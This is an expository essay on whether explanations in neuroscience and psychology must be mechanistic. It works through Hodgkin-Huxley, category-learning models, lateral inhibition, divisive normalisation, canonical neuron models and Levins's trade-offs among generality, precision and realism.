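where G_Na is the membrane's maximum conductance for sodium (how easily sodium can cross it), V is the voltage and V_Na is the voltage at which there is no net flow of sodium. The variables m and h change with voltage and time. Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively imagined that sodium can cross at a site in the membrane only when three activation particles are in place, each with probability m, and an inactivation particle is out of the way, with probability h. If m = 0.5 and h = 0.8, then m³h = 0.1, so the conductance is a tenth of its maximum.

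They warned that the success of the equations was not evidence for this picture, and Craver takes this to mean that they did not regard the equations as an explanation of the spike. The missing cause of the permeability changes turned out to be ion channels. Many scientists were suspicious of this idea at first, and at annual meetings of the Biophysical Society from 1965 to 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare that the word had no mechanistic implications. Researchers later isolated the channel proteins, worked out their sequences and showed that they change shape to let ions through. A slight movement of charge accompanies the opening of sodium channels. It seems to play no role in the cell's signalling, but a how-actually model of the channel still has to account for it.

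This example shows how lenient 3M is. The voltage and the sodium current are real, and changes in voltage do change the conductance, so the equations seem to meet Kaplan's "at least one" standard. Craver accepts that the equations, together with what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions and membranes, gave a partial explanation of the spike. His criticism is most convincing for the changes in permeability. Scientists can therefore understand one part of a mechanism well and another part hardly at all.

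### Functional explanations without located parts

Weiskopf agrees that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are a phenomenal model, but he denies that the same is true of many models in psychology, even when nobody can locate their elements in the brain.

One of his examples is ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. It stores every example it is given and compares new things with all of them. "Attentional gates" determine how much each property counts. Suppose a simplified version has stored one small red object in category A and one large blue object in category B, and must classify a small blue object. If size and colour count equally, the two categories are equally likely. Suppose instead that size counts more, so that similarity is e^(−d), where d is 2 for a difference in size and 0.5 for a difference in colour. The new object's similarity is then e^(−0.5), or about 0.61,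 to A and e^(−2), or about 0.14, to B. If the probability of each category is proportional to similarity, the model chooses A about 82% of the time.

Craver counts the parts of a mechanism as real only if they have stable properties, can be detected in several independent ways, can be manipulated, and exist under normal conditions. Weiskopf argues that the attentional gates in ALCOVE, a model of category learning, meet all four requirements, although there may be no gate at any particular place in the brain. Experimenters can test for these gates by rewarding people for attending to size or by distracting them. Weiskopf concludes that such models can be explanatory without being mechanistic, since they can be well confirmed, can be used to answer what-if questions, and describe some of the real causal structure.

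This is a good reply to the charge that functional models only redescribe behaviour, but it less clearly shows a separate kind of explanation, because 3M also allows variables to stand for properties and organisation. Barberis says that Piccinini and Craver accept that the neural basis of a functional component may be too diffuse to locate. Weiskopf objects that if parts can be spread over much of the cortex, it is hard to see what the word "mechanism" still rules out. So the disagreement is to some extent about what counts as a part.

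But they also disagree about how much of a model can be fictional. JIM, a model of object recognition, represents objects as arrangements of simple solids such as blocks and cones. It marks which features belong together by making their units fire at the same time, using links that carry signals at effectively infinite speed. JIM's creators admitted that this assumption is clearly incorrect, although they thought the task didn't require so much speed. Weiskopf thinks the model loses nothing of interest, because the brain does synchronise distant activity somehow. That may be right for many questions about recognition, but the links can't help explain how the brain achieves synchrony, or what would happen if signals between distant areas took longer to arrive.

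Functional models are also testable without neural data. Someone could tell the tally network from the difference network from behaviour alone, by setting both inputs to 0.5.

Lawrence Shapiro's reply to Piccinini and Craver, which Rumana discusses, relies on a real case of this kind. In Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s, people saw a short list of numbers and then a test number, and pulled one of two levers to show whether the test number had been on the list. If they searched one item at a time and stopped at a match, a number on a list of five would take three comparisons on average and a missing number would take five, and longer lists would widen the gap. Sternberg found that it made little difference whether the number was on the list, and concluded that people check the whole list before answering.

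Shapiro argues that this explains the lack of a difference, and that naming the brain cells involved would add nothing to the explanation. But the psychologist James Townsend later showed that some models that search the whole list at once predict similar response times, so Sternberg's account may be only a how-possibly model. This weakens the evidence for the account, but it doesn't mean that the account would be incomplete if it were true.

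Rumana accepts that the mechanism sketch argument fails for questions like Sternberg's, which ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, and thinks it also fails for explanations of general types of behaviour. Rumana defends the argument only for complete explanations of particular events. A complete explanation of one person's response on one trial would have to include everything that made a difference to it, including facts about the person's brain. This defence is plausible, but it means the argument doesn't apply to most of the explanations that psychologists want.

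### Lateral inhibition in two kinds of eye

Lateral inhibition is a good test case for the dispute because biologists know both its function and much of its machinery. Active cells reduce the responses of their neighbours, which exaggerates edges. Suppose a row of six cells receives light of brightness 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, and each cell's response is its own brightness minus a fifth of the brightness at each of its two neighbours. The four inner cells respond with 6, 4, 14 and 12, so the response dips just before the edge and peaks just after it.

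The horseshoe crab's compound eyes consist of hundreds of small units, each with its own lens. In the 1950s, Keffer Hartline and Floyd Ratliff showed that these units inhibit one another. The cell that sends a unit's spikes towards the brain also has branches that inhibit neighbouring units. In the vertebrate retina, the light receptors respond with graded changes in voltage rather than spikes. Horizontal cells collect signals from many receptors and inhibit them in return, and other cells add inhibition deeper in the retina.

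A functionalist can use the same subtraction to explain the exaggerated edges in both eyes. This is multiple realisation. Mentioning horizontal cells would make the explanation false of the crab. Barberis reports that mechanists regard multiple realisation as compatible with their view, since different kinds of neural parts can carry out the same function. On this view, lateral inhibition is a schema that biologists complete differently for the crab and the vertebrate. The schema can be true of both eyes without being a complete explanation of either.

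Which side is right depends on what one wants to explain. The subtraction seems to be enough to explain why both eyes exaggerate edges, and naming the cells adds nothing. But it is not enough to explain what happens when a drug blocks the vertebrate's horizontal cells. The drug would weaken the inhibition without silencing the receptors. The crab has no separate horizontal cells to block, because the same cells carry both the signal and the inhibition.

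Some of the missing detail, however, is functional rather than structural. In the crab's eye, inhibition depends on how strongly the neighbours *respond*, not just on how much light they receive. Light on a third unit can therefore inhibit the second and so increase the response of the first. The simple subtraction above doesn't predict this, but it can be corrected without mentioning cells, by making inhibition depend on the neighbours' output. So further functional analysis can fill a gap in a functional analysis, as Weiskopf maintains.

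The philosopher Jaegwon Kim was sceptical that generalisations carry over between different realisations. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and Kim argued that what we learn about one need not be true of the other. Between the two eyes, the exaggeration of edges carries over because it follows from the subtraction, but the effects of drugs and injuries may differ. Ross goes further and argues that some models explain behaviour shared by physically different neurons without meeting 3M.

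### The autonomy of psychology

Piccinini and Craver's position gives psychologists more independence from neuroscience than it might seem to. According to Barberis, it lets them choose which phenomena to explain, which experiments to run and which concepts to use, and gives them some choice in how evidence from neighbouring fields constrains them. But on their position, psychological explanations are still not distinct from explanations of neural mechanisms.

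Weiskopf accepts that neural evidence can inform and constrain psychological models, but he doesn't expect their elements to match neural parts one for one. His own examples show some overlap. SUSTAIN, another model of categorisation, groups similar examples into clusters. Its developers have proposed that the hippocampus builds the clusters and that the prefrontal cortex directs their storage and retrieval. Weiskopf replies that these areas have many other functions, and that the model's store of examples is probably spread widely across the cortex. That is a reason not to expect a neat mapping, but if the proposal is right, researchers can use it to predict which functions should suffer after damage to the hippocampus, which they can't do from the behavioural model alone.

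Rumana suggests a different basis for autonomy. In Sternberg's experiment, pulling a certain lever was correct partly because of the instructions and the list, which were outside the participant's head. An explanation of how people get the answer *right* therefore has to include the task as well as the mechanism. Rumana leaves open whether tasks are independent of mechanisms, and a mechanist could treat the instructions as part of the mechanism's surroundings. But even a complete description of what happened in the participant's brain would not show whether the response was a mistake.

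## Computations shared by different mechanisms

The horseshoe crab's eye and the vertebrate retina perform the same simple subtraction with different cells. In *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, Carandini and Heeger (2011) describe normalization, a more elaborate operation found in many more places, from the fruit fly's sense of smell to a monkey's estimates of reward. They call it a canonical neural computation, meaning a standard operation that brains apply to different problems in different regions and species. Another example is linear filtering, in which a neuron weights its inputs and adds them up. If very different mechanisms perform the same computation, describing those mechanisms may not explain why the computation is so common.

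### Divisive normalisation

Carandini and Heeger's main example is divisive normalisation. Each neuron has a drive, D, which is the excitation it gets from the stimulus. Its response is this drive raised to a power, divided by a constant plus the summed activity of a pool of neurons:

R_j = γ D_jⁿ / (σⁿ + Σ_k D_kⁿ)

Here γ scales the response, σ sets how strong the drive must be before the response levels off, and n increases the difference between strong and weak drives. The pool consists of the neuron's neighbours and usually the neuron itself.

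If γ and σ are 1 and n is 2, a neuron with a drive of 3 and no active neighbours responds with 9/(1 + 9) = 0.90. If a neighbour has a drive of 4, the first neuron's response falls to 9/(1 + 9 + 16) = 9/26, or about 0.35, and the neighbour's response is 16/26, or about 0.62. When both drives are ten times stronger, the responses barely change, to 0.36 and 0.64. A neuron that subtracted a fixed share of its neighbour's drive would respond ten times as strongly. Division therefore keeps the relative strengths of the drives and mostly discards their overall strength.

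Heeger first used the normalisation model in the early 1990s for the primary visual cortex (V1), where many cells respond best to stripes at one orientation. A cell that prefers vertical stripes may not respond to horizontal ones shown alone, yet respond less to vertical stripes when horizontal ones are laid over them. A cell that only added up weighted inputs wouldn't show this drop, but the model predicts it because the horizontal stripes drive other cells in the pool.

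The model also predicts that stripes that weakly excite the cell when shown alone will suppress it when shown with stripes that excite it strongly. Suppose n is 1 and the response to two sets of stripes, with contrasts c₁ and c₂, is (c₁ + 0.2c₂)/(1 + c₁ + c₂). At a contrast of 4, the second set alone gives a response of 0.16 and the first set alone gives 0.80. Adding the second set to the first, also at a contrast of 4, lowers the response from 0.80 to 0.53. Recordings from V1 show this reversal.

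The equation has also helped explain conflicting results about attention. In some experiments, attending to a stimulus affected a neuron as if the stimulus had more contrast, which makes little difference once the response has levelled off. In others, attention scaled up the response even to strong stimuli. Carandini and Heeger describe a model in which attention multiplies the drive before the division. If a neuron has a drive of 3 and no active neighbours, and attention doubles its drive, the response rises only from 9/10 (0.90) to 36/37 (0.97). But if a large stimulus also gives three unattended neighbours a drive of 3 each, the response rises from 9/37 (0.24) to 36/64 (0.56). The model thus attributes the conflicting results to differences in stimulus size and the spread of attention, regardless of how neurons carry out the division. A later behavioural study that varied stimulus size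 and the spread of attention supported the model.

### Many ways to divide

Researchers have proposed several biophysical mechanisms that could produce the division.

| Proposed mechanism | How it would weaken the response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presynaptic inhibition | Neurons in the pool inhibit the endings that deliver the drive | In the fruit fly, blocking inhibition greatly reduces the suppression that a second odour causes |
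| Adaptation within a light receptor | Background light lowers the cell's own sensitivity | The normalisation equation fits recordings from turtle cones well |
| Shunting inhibition | Open channels make the membrane leakier, so the same current changes the voltage less | Responses should also become faster. They do in the retina, but the evidence from V1 is mixed |
| Synaptic depression | A synapse that carries both signals weakens with use | It could explain suppression by overlapping stripes in V1, but not by surrounding stripes, whose signals arrive by other routes |
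| Weaker background activity | Random fluctuations that help a cell reach its threshold become smaller | Background activity in V1 does fall as contrast rises |
| Less amplification | A circuit in the cortex boosts incoming signals less | This is a possibility suggested by models of cortical circuits |

Several of these six mechanisms are rival or complementary proposals about V1, where the mechanism is still uncertain, so the list does not establish six realisations of one computation. Comparing different systems gives better evidence for multiple realisation. Blocking inhibition removes most of the suppression in the fly's antennal lobe, the first stage of smell processing in its brain. In V1, blocking GABA-A receptors, through which much of the brain's inhibition works, leaves suppression by overlapping stripes unaffected. In the light receptor, much of the adjustment happens inside a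 single cell.

The arrangement of the neurons can differ too. A feedforward circuit adds up the pool's drives and then divides. A feedback circuit can reach the same result using only the neurons' final responses, without adding up the drives or dividing. Suppose the squared drives are 9 and 16, and the circuit multiplies each by 1 minus the sum of the two responses. The responses settle at 9/26 and 16/26, because these add up to 25/26, which leaves a multiplier of 1/26.

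Louie and Glimcher (2019) hold that evolution conserves the algorithmic form of a canonical computation rather than its biological implementation. But the two circuits reach the same answer by different steps, so in Marr's terms they compute the same function with different algorithms. They could also behave differently just after a stimulus changes, before the feedback settles.

### Explaining why a circuit normalises

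Carandini and Heeger considered whether normalisation is widespread because a single standard circuit is. They rejected this idea because the circuits that perform it differ, and concluded that "the answer has to do with computation, not mechanism." In 2014, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta developed this into an argument against the mechanist view.

Chirimuuta argues from the history of the model. In 1994, Carandini and Heeger proposed shunting inhibition as the mechanism in V1 and derived the equation from a fairly realistic model of a neuron's membrane. Later measurements conflicted with the proposal, and they looked for other mechanisms. Nobody had managed to fill in the parts, so the equation would have been a failure if it were only a mechanism sketch. Yet scientists found more and more uses for it during the same period. Chirimuuta concludes that its value doesn't lie in representing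 parts of a mechanism.

On her account, it lies in helping to explain why a circuit behaves as it does. She calls models that do this "I-minimal", where the I stands for both "interpretative" and "informational". They leave out biophysical details to describe how neurons process information, and the explanation then shows why processing it that way is useful. This is close to the second half of Marr's computational level, which concerns why the cash register adds.

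Chirimuuta's standard of usefulness is efficient coding, the idea that neurons should transmit as much information as they can for the resources they use. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that early vision therefore removes redundancy, which is information that several neurons repeat. For example, suppose an image patch has a contrast of 1 or 10, and each of 100 neurons responds to a different local detail with a strength of 1 or 2 times that contrast. All these possibilities are equally likely, and the details are independent of each other. Each neuron then has four possible responses (1, 2, 10 and 20), which take 2 bits, so the group uses 200 bits. But the patch contains only 101 bits, one for the contrast and one for each detail. The other 99 bits are redundant because every neuron repeats the contrast.

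Each neuron can estimate the contrast from the pool. If it divides its response by that estimate, only the detail remains. The group then needs 100 bits, and one more signal can carry the contrast. Real images are less regular than this example, but their neighbouring parts do tend to be similar. Chirimuuta cites simulations by Schwartz and Simoncelli in which normalisation made model neurons' responses to natural images and sounds more independent. After normalisation, neurons in the fly's antennal lobe are also more independent of one another than the receptor neurons that feed them.

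Chirimuuta claims that such models need no mapping onto a mechanism. Normalisation only partly tests this claim, because the sum in its denominator could be read as a rough description of inhibition. Her second example avoids this problem because none of its terms stands for a part of a neuron or circuit. Many cells in V1 have receptive fields that fit a Gabor function, a pattern of light and dark bands that fades out from the centre. A small field with few bands locates a stimulus precisely but gives a poor estimate of how closely its stripes are spaced, and a large field does the opposite. The Gabor function minimises the combined uncertainty, so one reason for cells to have such fields is that they need both kinds of information.

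This explanation answers what-if questions of the kind Woodward describes. For example, if V1 had no use for information about the spacing of stripes, we would expect its receptive fields to be better at locating things. Chirimuuta also cites work by Wainwright and colleagues suggesting that the visual system changes how it removes redundancy when the statistics of its input change. This is good evidence because it shows that the code depends on the statistics that are supposed to explain it.

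A benefit alone would be much weaker evidence. Carandini and Heeger list several other benefits of normalisation, such as greater sensitivity and easier recognition of an odour at different concentrations. Neurons that encode reward might use it to distinguish both $1 from $2 and $1 million from $2 million. With so many possible benefits, researchers can easily find one for almost any circuit that normalises. To explain why a particular circuit normalises, they need evidence that the proposed benefit helped to produce or maintain the normalisation. Chirimuuta assumes that evolution, development or short-term adaptation tends to improve the brain's codes, but not that the brain is optimal.

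### Very different neurons, one equation

Ross's case against the mechanist view concerns how neurons start to fire. In 1948 Hodgkin passed steady currents into single crab neurons and sorted them into three classes. Class I neurons fire very slowly when the current is just strong enough to make them fire, and speed up smoothly as it increases. Class II neurons start at a higher frequency, which changes little as the current increases. Class III neurons can't keep firing.

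Biologists have since found class I neurons in crustaceans and rats, and most neurons in the mammalian cortex belong to this class. Their mechanisms vary greatly. There are over 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen types of ion channel. Ross asks why neurons that differ this much all start firing in the same way.

Her answer uses a mathematical reduction. A detailed model of a neuron has many variables, some of which change much faster than others. Modellers first replace the fast ones with the values they quickly approach, which is an idealisation. This leaves two variables, one for the cell's voltage and one for its recovery after a spike. In every class I model, the same thing happens as the current rises. The resting state and the threshold for firing move together, merge and disappear, leaving a closed loop that the neuron travels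 around again and again. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that all models with this transition can be transformed into a single "canonical model":

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

The angle θ gives the neuron's stage in the firing cycle, with one full turn for each spike, and θ′ is how fast the angle changes. The input is r, measured so that steady firing begins just above 0. If r is −0.25, θ′ is 0 at about −53° and 53°. The neuron rests at −53°, and 53° is the threshold, so a small push dies away but a push past 53° causes a spike. As r rises to 0, the two angles meet at 0°, and above 0 there is no resting state.

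The equation also shows why firing can be so slow when r is just above zero. If r is 0.01, θ′ is 2 at 180° but only 0.02 at 0°, so the neuron spends most of its time near 0°, where it used to rest. A full turn takes π/√r, so the firing frequency is proportional to √r. It rises from zero and doubles each time r quadruples, whichever channels the neuron has.

Ross argues that this model fails 3M, the mechanists' requirement that the terms in an explanatory model match parts and causal relations in the mechanism. The variable r is an input from outside, and θ describes the state of the whole neuron. Kaplan and Craver might say that the model only describes input and output. They have also written that finding a similar pattern in other systems "does nothing to explain the phenomenon we wanted to explain". Ross replies that, in this case, the similarity is the phenomenon neuroscientists want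 to explain.

She borrows her account of such explanations from Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics who distinguishes asking why something happens in one case from asking why it happens across many cases. For example, very different materials can behave alike near a phase transition, such as the point where a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. Physicists explain this by repeatedly removing small-scale detail from their descriptions of the materials and showing that the descriptions converge. The materials form a "universality class", and a minimal model is a very simple member of that class. The demonstration that the missing details don't affect the shared behaviour justifies using the model.

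Chirimuuta thought neuroscience had no equivalent of this mathematics, but Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem looks fairly close to one. Normalisation has no such theorem, and nobody has shown that the mechanisms in the fly and the retina must produce the same equation once their details are removed. Chirimuuta explains the similarity between these systems by their similar needs, while Ross explains the similarity in her case by showing that the differences between the mechanisms don't affect the result.

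However, the theorem assumes that the resting state and the threshold merge in the right way, and class II neurons show that this doesn't always happen. It also doesn't explain why so many neurons with different channels have this transition. Perhaps neurons benefit from being able to fire at any rate because this lets them signal small differences in input, which would be an explanation of Chirimuuta's kind. Explaining why a particular neuron has the transition would also require looking at its channels.

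### Are shared computations still mechanisms?

Mechanists have replied that multiple realisation doesn't exclude these models from their framework. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects the argument that the mechanisms are so diverse that modelling them has limited explanatory value. In *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation*, Wajnerman Paz (2017) argues that the usual interpretation of these models in neuroscience is already mechanistic.

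There is a good case that the normalisation equation describes a causal pattern, although a very abstract one. The equation implies that a neuron's response will fall if an experimenter increases the drive to the rest of the pool. This is a claim about an intervention, and it holds in the fly and in V1. It is also a claim about organisation, since it concerns which neurons affect which others.

Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, makes the reply more exact. A higher-order mechanism consists of generalised components, such as logic gates, that have the same causal properties in many physical systems. Scientists arrive at it by studying real systems and then leaving out details of the material. Every step in the description must still match a step in each system it covers, and two higher-order mechanisms are of the same type only if they have the same components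 organised in the same way.

By this test, the feedforward and feedback circuits above are different higher-order mechanisms. The feedforward circuit adds up the drives and divides by the total, while the feedback circuit adds up the responses and multiplies. Both circuits satisfy the normalisation equation, so it can't describe the components of either. Fuentes's account allows for this, because he separates abstract mechanisms from the functions they compute and places only the mechanisms at Marr's algorithmic level. But then the fly and the monkey may share only a function, and Chirimuuta is right that knowing the function is different from knowing how a mechanism works.

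The two sides often answer different questions, so they disagree less than they seem to. One question is why a circuit normalises, which is about what the computation is good for and how that helped to bring it about, and the other is how the circuit's parts carry it out. Chirimuuta compares this to the distinction in biology between evolutionary causes and the immediate causes inside an organism. Ross accepts that a mechanistic explanation can show why any single neuron has class I excitability. Siegel and Craver apply 3M only to explanations of how a system's parts produce its behaviour, so an efficient coding explanation doesn't have to meet it. However, the stronger claim that every explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic fails.

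Facts about mechanisms are still relevant to the "why" question. Efficient coding explanations usually assume that spikes use energy, so it is better to send more information with fewer of them. How much energy a spike uses depends on the cell's machinery, including the pumps that restore its ion gradients afterward. If spikes used no energy, there would be less reason to avoid repeating the contrast a hundred times.

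## Does more detail make a better explanation?

Every explanation of a brain leaves most of the brain out. Mechanists accept this as readily as their critics do, but the two sides disagree about whether an explanation is worse for what it omits. That depends partly on the reason for the omission, and it is easy to mix up four different ones:

- A description that specifies more fits fewer possible systems, which is a matter of logic.
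- People can't follow a description that contains too much, which is a cognitive limit.
- Details cost time and money to measure, so researchers often lack the evidence to fill them in.
- Different purposes need different details, which is a practical reason.

Better instruments weaken the evidential reason for leaving out detail, and better diagrams and software weaken the cognitive one, but nothing changes the logical one. So a researcher who leaves out a retina's wiring because nobody has mapped it should probably add it once somebody does, but one who leaves it out so that the explanation also covers the horseshoe crab's eye should still leave it out.

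### Levins on model building

Much of this discussion goes back to *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966), in which the ecologist Richard Levins asked how to model many species that evolve while their numbers and environment change. He thought a "brute force" model that included everything would need perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, and he gave three reasons why it wouldn't work. Many of the parameters would take a lifetime each to measure. The equations had no exact solution and were too much for even good computers. And even if they were solved, the answer would be a complicated expression of sums and products that "would have no meaning for us".

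The first of these obstacles is evidential and the third is cognitive. The second has weakened the most, since computers are now vastly more powerful. But a faster computer doesn't help with the third, and may make it worse by producing more numbers to understand. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, raises the same worry about models of the brain. Without idealisation, such a model may be as complex as the brain itself and therefore just as hard to understand, a problem known as Bonini's paradox.

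Levins also claimed that modellers can't maximise generality, precision and realism at once. (Realism is roughly how truthfully a model represents the causes at work.) Many fishery biologists give up generality to get accurate short-term predictions for particular populations. Physicists who move into ecology tend to give up realism, writing general equations that ignore time lags and the animals' physiological states and hoping the errors cancel out. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models assume only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and they predict inequalities, such as a difference between tropical and temperate species, instead of exact numbers.

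How much detail to include depends partly on the purpose. The founders of population genetics, Haldane, Fisher and Wright, all assumed a constant environment, although they knew that environments change. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. A selection pressure that varies between 0.001 and 0.01 has an effect between those of constant pressures of 0.001 and 0.01, so including the variation would have complicated their models without helping to answer that question. By 1966, biologists were asking how variable environments affect evolution, and assuming a constant environment would have left out what they wanted to study.

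It is often hard to know in advance whether an omission is harmless. Levins recommended building several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results on which they agree, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, he used three quite different models to argue that uncertain environments favour species that can live in a wide range of conditions. Other results are fragile. From a standard equation for population growth, one can derive that species able to multiply faster have smaller populations on average. Levins pointed out that a single extra term, for deaths from predators, can reverse this:

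dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

Here x is the size of the population, r is how fast it can grow, K is the number the environment can support, and p is the rate at which predators kill. The population settles where the right-hand side is zero, at x = K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, the population settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5, so the species that multiplies faster now has the larger population.

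*Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) interprets Levins's article as mainly a defence of using several idealised models together. That seems right, and it makes his position more modest than the slogan about three virtues suggests. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that the three virtues can't always vary independently, in which case there is no necessary trade-off between them. The equation above may be an example. If p can be zero or more, the equation covers every population that the simpler version covered and others, and it represents more of the causes. It is therefore more general and more realistic, but less precise, because the simpler version fixes p at exactly 0.

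### What precision rules out

That loss of precision is an example of a general result. Weisberg (2004), in *Qualitative Theory and Chemical Explanation*, discussed a trade-off between precision and generality in chemistry, where some theorists recommend highly idealised models for understanding even though other models predict better. Matthewson and Weisberg (2008), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, distinguished several kinds of trade-off, from the weakest, where more of one virtue makes the other harder to achieve, to strict trade-offs, where more of either always means less of the other.

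They argue that precision trades off strictly against generality, if generality means the number of *possible* systems a set of models applies to. Barberis sets out the proof, which keeps apart the description a scientist writes down, the models that fit the description, and the real or possible systems that the models represent:

1. A description picks out a set of models.
2. A more precise version of that description picks out only some of those models.
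3. The smaller set of models applies to only some of the possible systems that the larger set applied to.
4. So the more precise description is less general, and the same reasoning in reverse shows that a more general description is less precise.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which can be any whole number from 1 to 10. This description covers ten models, one for each value. Restricting the parameter to values from 4 to 6 leaves three models, and systems with any of the other seven values no longer fit. The argument also works if the parameter can be any real number. Both ranges then contain infinitely many values, but the range from 4 to 6 is still only part of the range from 1 to 10.

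The third step assumes that the discarded models applied to at least one possible system that the remaining models don't. Whether that is true depends on how closely a model has to match a system. Suppose the only possible systems have whole-number values from 1 to 10, and a modeller accepts any model whose value is within 4 of the system's. The model with value 4 then covers systems 1 to 8, and the model with value 6 covers systems 2 to 10. The three remaining models therefore cover all ten systems, so the extra precision hasn't reduced the number of systems covered.

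Even when the assumption holds, the proof only compares a description with a more precise version of itself. The range from 4 to 6 is narrower than the range from 7 to 10, but neither contains the other, so the proof doesn't show which is more general. The proof also concerns possible systems, which may differ greatly from actual ones. If every actual system has a value of 5, the range from 4 to 6 covers just as many of them as the range from 0 to 10. A model of foxes and rabbits could add that animals store their genes in DNA. This would rule out imaginable creatures with a different chemistry, but no known animal.

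Other trade-offs are less strict. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, argues that philosophers have concentrated on how models represent things and overlooked many pragmatic trade-offs. Rice's main example, the trade-off between experiment and applicability, has no strict theoretical limit, and the best balance varies a lot from case to case. Similarly, the cognitive, evidential and practical reasons for leaving out detail can be very strong without being laws of logic.

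This doesn't yet show that generality makes an explanation better. "Something happens in the eye" applies to nearly every possible eye and explains nothing. Matthewson and Weisberg make the more limited claim that treating many systems in a common framework can help theorists find the shared features responsible for a pattern. This is plausible when the systems share a pattern with a common source, as the two eyes seem to with lateral inhibition.

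### Barberis's dilemma

Barberis uses the proof against Piccinini and Craver, who hold that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation and also that functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. He thinks they can't have both. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The best way to understand the claim that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation is that the two share the same standards for a good explanation.
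2. People who give functional analyses value generality, and they give up precision about neural structure to get it.
3. Either mechanists also count generality as a standard for good explanations, or they don't.
4. If they do, it can be reasonable to give up structural detail for generality. Some functional analyses are then satisfactory as they stand.
5. If they don't, the two kinds of explanation have different standards. Functional analysis is then not a kind of mechanistic explanation.

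Barberis thinks mechanists should take the first option and that Craver already has. In a 2009 paper, Craver compared three ways of picturing the hippocampus. Ramón y Cajal drew the locations and shapes of the neurons in particular specimens. Textbook diagrams show a circuit of three excitatory synapses and omit the inhibitory neurons. Computational models show only what each region does, and would apply to anything with the same functional organisation. Craver accepted that even the computational models can explain something, and he warned that describing mechanisms in maximal detail "threatens to make each particular mechanism a kind unto itself".

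One weak point in the dilemma is that precision and structural detail are different things. "Each cell's response falls by exactly a fifth of the brightness at each neighbour" is precise, but it mentions no particular type of cell. "Horizontal cells carry the inhibition, at some strength between zero and a half" names a part but is vague about the numbers. A crab's eye with a strength of 0.2 could fit only the first description, and a vertebrate retina with a strength of 0.3 could fit only the second. Neither description is a more precise version of the other, so the proof doesn't apply to them. But it does apply if someone adds horizontal cells to the first description. Piccinini and Craver recommend this kind of change, adding structure to an existing functional analysis.

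The fifth step is weaker, because two explanations could belong to the same kind even if the people who give them care about somewhat different things. A pocket dictionary and a twenty-volume one are both dictionaries, although their editors disagree about how much to include. Barberis avoids this objection by defining explanations of the same kind as ones that share standards, but mechanists don't have to accept that definition.

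Mechanists can also value generality without treating it as a standard for explanations. They might like general models because they are easier to learn and reuse. Mechanists could then reject both options, as long as they can show that these advantages are separate from how well a model explains.

### All the relevant details

In 2020, Craver and Kaplan responded to critics who had accused mechanists of believing that a model is complete only if it describes everything about a mechanism, and that every added detail improves it. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver rejects this reading and points to his earlier remarks on how unwieldy complete descriptions would be. But the notes also raise a fair question about what sort of ideal a complete description is if perhaps nobody should reach it. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich, quoted by Barberis, doubts that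 a complete and accurate description would even count as a model.

Craver and Kaplan argue that an explanation is complete when it includes all the *relevant* details. Which details are relevant depends on a contrast, because someone who requests an explanation is asking why one thing happened rather than another.

Lateral inhibition illustrates this. In the row of six cells discussed earlier, the brightness jumps from 10 to 20 after the third cell. If each cell's response is its own brightness minus a fraction s of each neighbour's, the fourth cell responds with 20 − 30s and the fifth with 20 − 40s. When s is 0.2, the responses are 14 and 12.

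An explanation of why the fourth cell responds more than the fifth, rather than equally, needs to include the inhibition and the dimmer light on the third cell, but not the exact strength of the inhibition. The difference between the two responses is 10 times that strength, so it is positive for any inhibition. The exact strength does matter if the question is why the fourth cell's response is 14 rather than 13, because a strength of about 0.233 would have given 13. The type of cell would matter too if the question were about the drug that blocks horizontal cells.

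On Craver and Kaplan's view, abstraction has other benefits that are good reasons to leave out detail, but they don't make an explanation better. For example, a short description is easier to remember, and one without cell types is easier to apply to another animal.

This position is more reasonable than the one critics attributed to mechanists, but it undermines much of Piccinini and Craver's case against functional analysis. If the question is why the fourth cell responds more than the fifth, the subtraction seems to contain everything relevant, and if so, it is not a sketch. Relevance also explains some of the benefits of generality. If the question is about the eyes of both crabs and vertebrates, leaving out horizontal cells does not sacrifice explanatory value for generality, because the question was already general.

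### Problems with contrasts

Contrasts fit awkwardly with the rest of the mechanists' view. Mechanists usually describe a mechanism as responsible for a phenomenon, and a phenomenon is something that happens. "Responding with 14 rather than 13" includes something that didn't happen. Cells can produce a response of 14, but it is odd to think of them as producing the contrast with 13. If each contrast had its own mechanism, there would also be far too many mechanisms. The same few cells would contain one for responding more than their neighbours, another for responding with 14 rather than 13, and so on without end.

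One way to repair the view is to keep a single mechanism for the actual response. The contrast is then between this mechanism and one that would have produced the alternative, and the relevant details are those that would have to change to turn one into the other.

An alternative outcome can usually come about in more than one way. The fourth cell would have responded with 13 if the inhibition had been slightly stronger, or if the third cell had received light of brightness 15. The contrast between 14 and 13 doesn't determine which comparison to make. In practice, an experimenter usually has one in mind, such as a difference between two animals or between two trials. That is a good way to choose, but it makes relevance depend partly on the questioner's interests, which Craver and Kaplan wanted to keep apart from the explanation itself.

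Contrasts also don't determine how far down an explanation should go. If the strength of the inhibition is relevant, then so, it seems, are the ion channels that determine it, and the atoms in those channels. Few people would want quarks in an explanation of spatial memory, though they'd expect the hippocampus. Woodward's later work suggests we can stop at the strength, because once it is fixed at 0.2, which channels fixed it makes no further difference to the response. The channels become relevant only if someone asks why the strength is 0.2. Mechanists don't claim to have solved this problem, and Siegel and Craver list finding the appropriate level of explanation among the unresolved issues.

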